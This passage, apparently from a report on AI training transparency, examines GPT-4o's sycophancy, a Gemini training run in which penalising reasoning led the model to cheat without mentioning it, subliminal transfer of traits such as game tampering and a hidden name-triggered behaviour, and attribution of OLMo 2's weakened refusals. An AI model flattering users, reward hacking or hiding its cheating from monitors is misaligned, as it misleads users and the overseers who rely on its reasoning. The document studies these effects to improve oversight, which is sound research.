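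OpenAI also gave its reasons for adding the new signal and releasing the update. The signal seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test used in the launch decision measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. This is a respectable design justification, with an alternative (holding the update back) and evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote it after the result and included no figures, but it is easier to believe because the company admits overruling its own testers.

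The causal account is weaker, and OpenAI calls it an "early assessment". Restoring the old version showed that something in the update had caused the flattery, but it undid all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which ones mattered. Retraining the update without the thumbs signal would have been a better test, but neither post reports such a test. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the flattery worse but had no evidence of a broad effect.

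Outsiders could check very little of this. They could collect flattering replies and compare system prompts. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions that commentators had found a change in the system prompt that might have been responsible. The suspicion was reasonable, and OpenAI did use the prompt to reduce the flattery, but it attributed the problem to training. OpenAI kept the reward signals, their weights and the users' ratings private, and later conceded that it had said too little about the changes even in its release notes.

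On a truthful form completed on 24 April, the training-process field would probably have listed user feedback among the reward signals. The decision rationale could have said, correctly, that a thumbs-down points to a bad answer and that users in a trial had liked the new version. An official who knew how much people enjoy being agreed with might have asked about flattery, which is a good argument for having the training-process field. But the form would have contained no sign of the problem, because OpenAI hadn't measured it.

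### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes there, since a model penalised for its reasoning may learn to hide its cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally broke this policy, because a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) was also applied to the written reasoning.

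Cheng (2026), in the LessWrong thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts | Up 26 per cent |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61 per cent |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2 to 36.4 per cent |

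The other two figures don't fit a 61 per cent fall in the number of shortcuts the model mentioned. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentioned 89 of them. A 26 per cent rise would bring the total to 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80. Mentioned shortcuts would then have fallen by only a tenth, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. This estimate is rough, because the 26 per cent refers to associated features, not confirmed shortcuts. Still, anyone who searched the reasoning for telltale words would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was probably cheating more.

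A model can reduce a penalty of this kind by cheating less or by writing less about cheating. Google compared the run with a similar one in which it had hidden the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that second run. The comparison is evidence of what would have happened without the accident, and OpenAI's account of the flattery has no such evidence. However, a single pair of runs could differ for other reasons, including chance.

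The comparison matters because silent cheating can have other causes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which open models were trained with a different, common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting version. With that penalty, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

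Google had a sound reason for the design it planned, but it accidentally ran a different one, so there was no design reason to give for the actual run. A record based on the plan would have been wrong, as a planned list of datasets would have been for the abandoned first attempt at Apertus 1.5. Only someone with access to the code or the logs could have corrected it. Outsiders had neither, and they couldn't query the model because Google never released it. They could test the general claim by training an open model with and without such a penalty, but they couldn't check Google's figures.

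The form would not have covered this run, because it applies only to models on the market. If the same mistake had affected a released model, the provider might have stated on the form, in good faith, that it doesn't penalise reasoning. Only a comparison with the logs would have revealed the error.

### Numbers that carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that appears to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

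1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student", normally a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

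The student often names the teacher's animal. In one set of experiments, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and in up to 50.4 per cent afterwards.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) produced the effect with more worrying traits. One teacher cheated at a chess task that a player could win only by tampering with the game. Its student was trained on the teacher's number lists and also received its probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position, which gave more information than the numbers alone. This student tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for students whose teachers didn't have the trait. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never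 for prompts with men's names, although its training data contained no names and no French.

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason, and a simplified version of it is short. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount v. For any input, let g be the gradient of the model's output (not of its loss). The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about v·g, the sum of each weight's change times its slope. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

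Δw = η(v·g)g

To see how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply by v:

v·Δw = η(v·g)² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the student's errors no longer have this form and the guarantee doesn't hold. The argument also doesn't show how much of the movement affects the trait.

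*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the shared starting point matters, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. It compared each student with control students that had learned from a model without the preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
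| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the lowest of these rates is well above chance, so the effect doesn't strictly require a shared starting point, but it is usually tiny without one.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them. In their experiments the effect peaked at a medium matrix size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of a Pythia model, and it still acquired the preference. "Artifact" is therefore too strong as a general description, although the effect may be fragile in the larger models that Nief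 and colleagues used. The effect was certainly sensitive to context in those models. Removing the system prompt that the wolf student had seen during fine-tuning cut its rate from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent.

An accurate description of the student's data would mention 10,000 number lists, written by a language model and filtered for format. A person could read every list and learn nothing more. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. The new lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in four OLMo models. A table of number frequencies could therefore contain much of the cause, but a person reading it would not recognise a fondness for elephants.

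A developer could also have good reasons for using such data, since it is cheap, contains no personal information and appears harmless. Both the training record and the developer's reasons would then be sound.

Researchers can explain this case better than the two company cases because they knew which trait to look for and had control students. They have also found part of the mechanism. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), fine-tuning gradually installs a direction in the student's internal activity that closely matches the one associated with the teacher's trait. Students of a neutral teacher show almost no match. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the acquired trait from the changes to the student's weights, without using the training data. Someone inspecting the weights may therefore find something they would miss in the data.

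Anyone with a few GPUs can repeat the experiments on open models. Repeating them on OpenAI's models is harder because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

A provider filling in the form truthfully would write under data cleaning that it had removed everything except numbers, which sounds reassuring. The field on how the provider obtained the data would be more useful if it listed the teacher, the instructions it had received and the model it came from. An expert could suspect a problem from those facts, but would have no reason to from the data alone.

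### A fault in a fully open model

OLMo 2 is fully open, so outsiders can investigate it almost as well as Ai2 can. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes one attempt, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri at the interpretability company Goodfire. They compared the 7-billion-parameter version just before and just after preference training, which uses pairs of accepted and rejected replies. Both checkpoints refused certain harmful requests. When the same requests came with an instruction about style or format, such as a word limit, the earlier checkpoint still refused but the later one often complied.

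To find the examples responsible, the researchers ran replies through the earlier checkpoint and averaged its internal activity over each reply. For a prompt on which the two checkpoints disagreed, they calculated

b = activity(later checkpoint's reply) − activity(earlier checkpoint's reply)

and averaged b over 150 such prompts. For each training example they calculated

d = activity(accepted reply) − activity(rejected reply)

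An example's score is the cosine similarity between b and d, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high score suggests that the example pushed the model in the direction it actually moved. In the highest-scoring examples, the request was harmful and often included detailed instructions about tone and format, and the accepted reply complied while the rejected one refused. Many of these pairs look mislabelled. An instruction about format may matter because it makes a new request resemble these examples.

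Goodfire then changed the data and repeated the preference training from Ai2's earlier checkpoint.

| Change to the 378,000 preference examples | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected replies in those 30,000 | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the replies | 84% |

The researchers tested on 120 prompts that they had not used to find the examples. Removing the examples did not lower scores in mathematics or instruction following, but swapping the labels slightly lowered mathematics scores. Once the researchers had b, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing. A gradient-based attribution method cost about $320 and an AI judge $500, and removing the examples they chose helped less.

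This result is causal, but it explains only part of the behaviour, since removing the suspect examples left more than a third of the harmful replies. Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training later improved Olmo 3's general abilities but made it more likely to answer harmful requests, for example when they were part of a fictional story. Here, too, Goodfire traced only part of the change to particular examples. Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher, says that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Ai2 has an obvious interest in publicising this, but the OLMo 2 retraining supports his claim.

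The data also contains examples that reward refusal, and nobody has explained why they didn't prevent the fault. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* raises the same problem with another behaviour of Olmo 3, which began to endorse users' delusions after preference training. The highest-scoring example favoured going along with the user and the lowest-scoring one favoured refusing. Attribution found both but could not show why the first kind prevailed. A related puzzle in *Watch the Weights* (2025) shows that relevant data doesn't guarantee the corresponding ability. Between 5 and 8 per cent of an OLMo model's sampled post-training data concerned mathematics, yet the model solved only 8.5 per cent of a standard set of school problems, compared with 80.6 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

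Ai2 had good grounds for preference training, which improved the model, but the same stage also weakened its refusals. A form for OLMo 2 might have mentioned that 20 models wrote the replies, but 300 words on data selection would hardly have revealed a set of doubtful labels. Those labels were already in a public dataset, but finding them took a targeted search. Outsiders could not have done that search without the dataset and the checkpoints, so the kinds of transparency are not wholly independent.

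### What each purpose requires

People want transparency for different purposes, and the four cases suggest which kind to ask for.

| Purpose | Kind needed most | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a result | Training documentation | Small omissions can change the result |
| Settling a copyright claim | Training documentation, mainly of the data | Another model may have written the data |
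| Assigning responsibility | Design justification, with dates | The run may not have followed the design |
| Repairing a fault | Explanation from training | Testing a repair takes data and checkpoints |
| Predicting behaviour in new settings | Explanation from training | Existing explanations cover few settings |

Reproducing a result means copying each setting, whether or not anyone had a reason for it. Goodfire could restart OLMo 2's preference training from the original checkpoint and compare the outcome with the official model. It was harder for researchers to reproduce Anthropic's finding that models which learn to cheat during reinforcement learning can become misaligned more broadly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, open models learned to cheat consistently, but the broader misalignment appeared only in some tests. Without Anthropic's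 models and training tasks, outsiders can't easily tell which difference in setup explains the different results.

A copyright claim usually depends on whether the company copied a work and how it obtained it. An author who suspects that a passage is in Ai2's preference data can search for it, without having to show how it affected the model. Attribution might become relevant if compensation depended on a work's contribution. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, on subliminal learning, a teacher model that had learned to count letters wrote answers to unrelated questions, and a student model trained on those answers improved its letter counting from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. If a student can acquire a skill this way, it may also benefit from books that only its teacher was trained on, and the student's data record wouldn't list them. To decide whether that counts as using the books,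 courts would need a record that names the teacher.

Responsibility depends heavily on what people knew and why they went ahead. OpenAI's account shows that its testers warned it and that it gave more weight to users' reactions. That would matter even if the thumbs signal turned out not to have contributed to the flattery. Blaming the company for the harm requires evidence only that the update as a whole caused it. Google's case shows why investigators need logs as well as stated reasons. An investigator who saw only the policy would think that Google had never penalised the reasoning, while someone with only the record of the run might think the penalty was intentional.

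Developers can sometimes fix a fault without explaining it. OpenAI still had the old version of GPT-4o and restored it within about a day, before it understood the cause of the fault, but it lost any improvements in the update. To keep them, it would have needed to know which change to remove, and even a partial explanation helps with that. Goodfire removed most of OLMo 2's harmful replies without fully explaining them, which it could do only because it had the data and a checkpoint from which to retrain.

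Prediction is the hardest purpose to serve. The wolf student's preference largely disappeared with a different system prompt. In the same experiments, a liking for cats passed on best with small LoRA matrices and a liking for eagles with larger ones, while a liking for dolphins didn't pass on at all. The theory of subliminal learning doesn't predict any of this. Prediction has been more successful with Olmo 3. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted which values the model would express more or less strongly after preference training, using only the preference data and the model from before that training. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

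*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tests similar methods on more models and calls the results "somewhat inconclusive". Many of the values are correlated with a model's general willingness to refuse, so a method that detected only that willingness could score well. The predictions also cover one fixed set of questions, and good scores on familiar tests gave OpenAI no sign of the flattery.

Developers can only write tests for behaviours they have thought of, whereas predictions from the training data can reveal others. Ai2 reports that Goodfire's method picked out a cluster of training examples about characters who relax in a pond, pass wind and kill the fish. Preference training had made Olmo 3 more willing to write such stories, and developers would be very unlikely to include them in a safety test.
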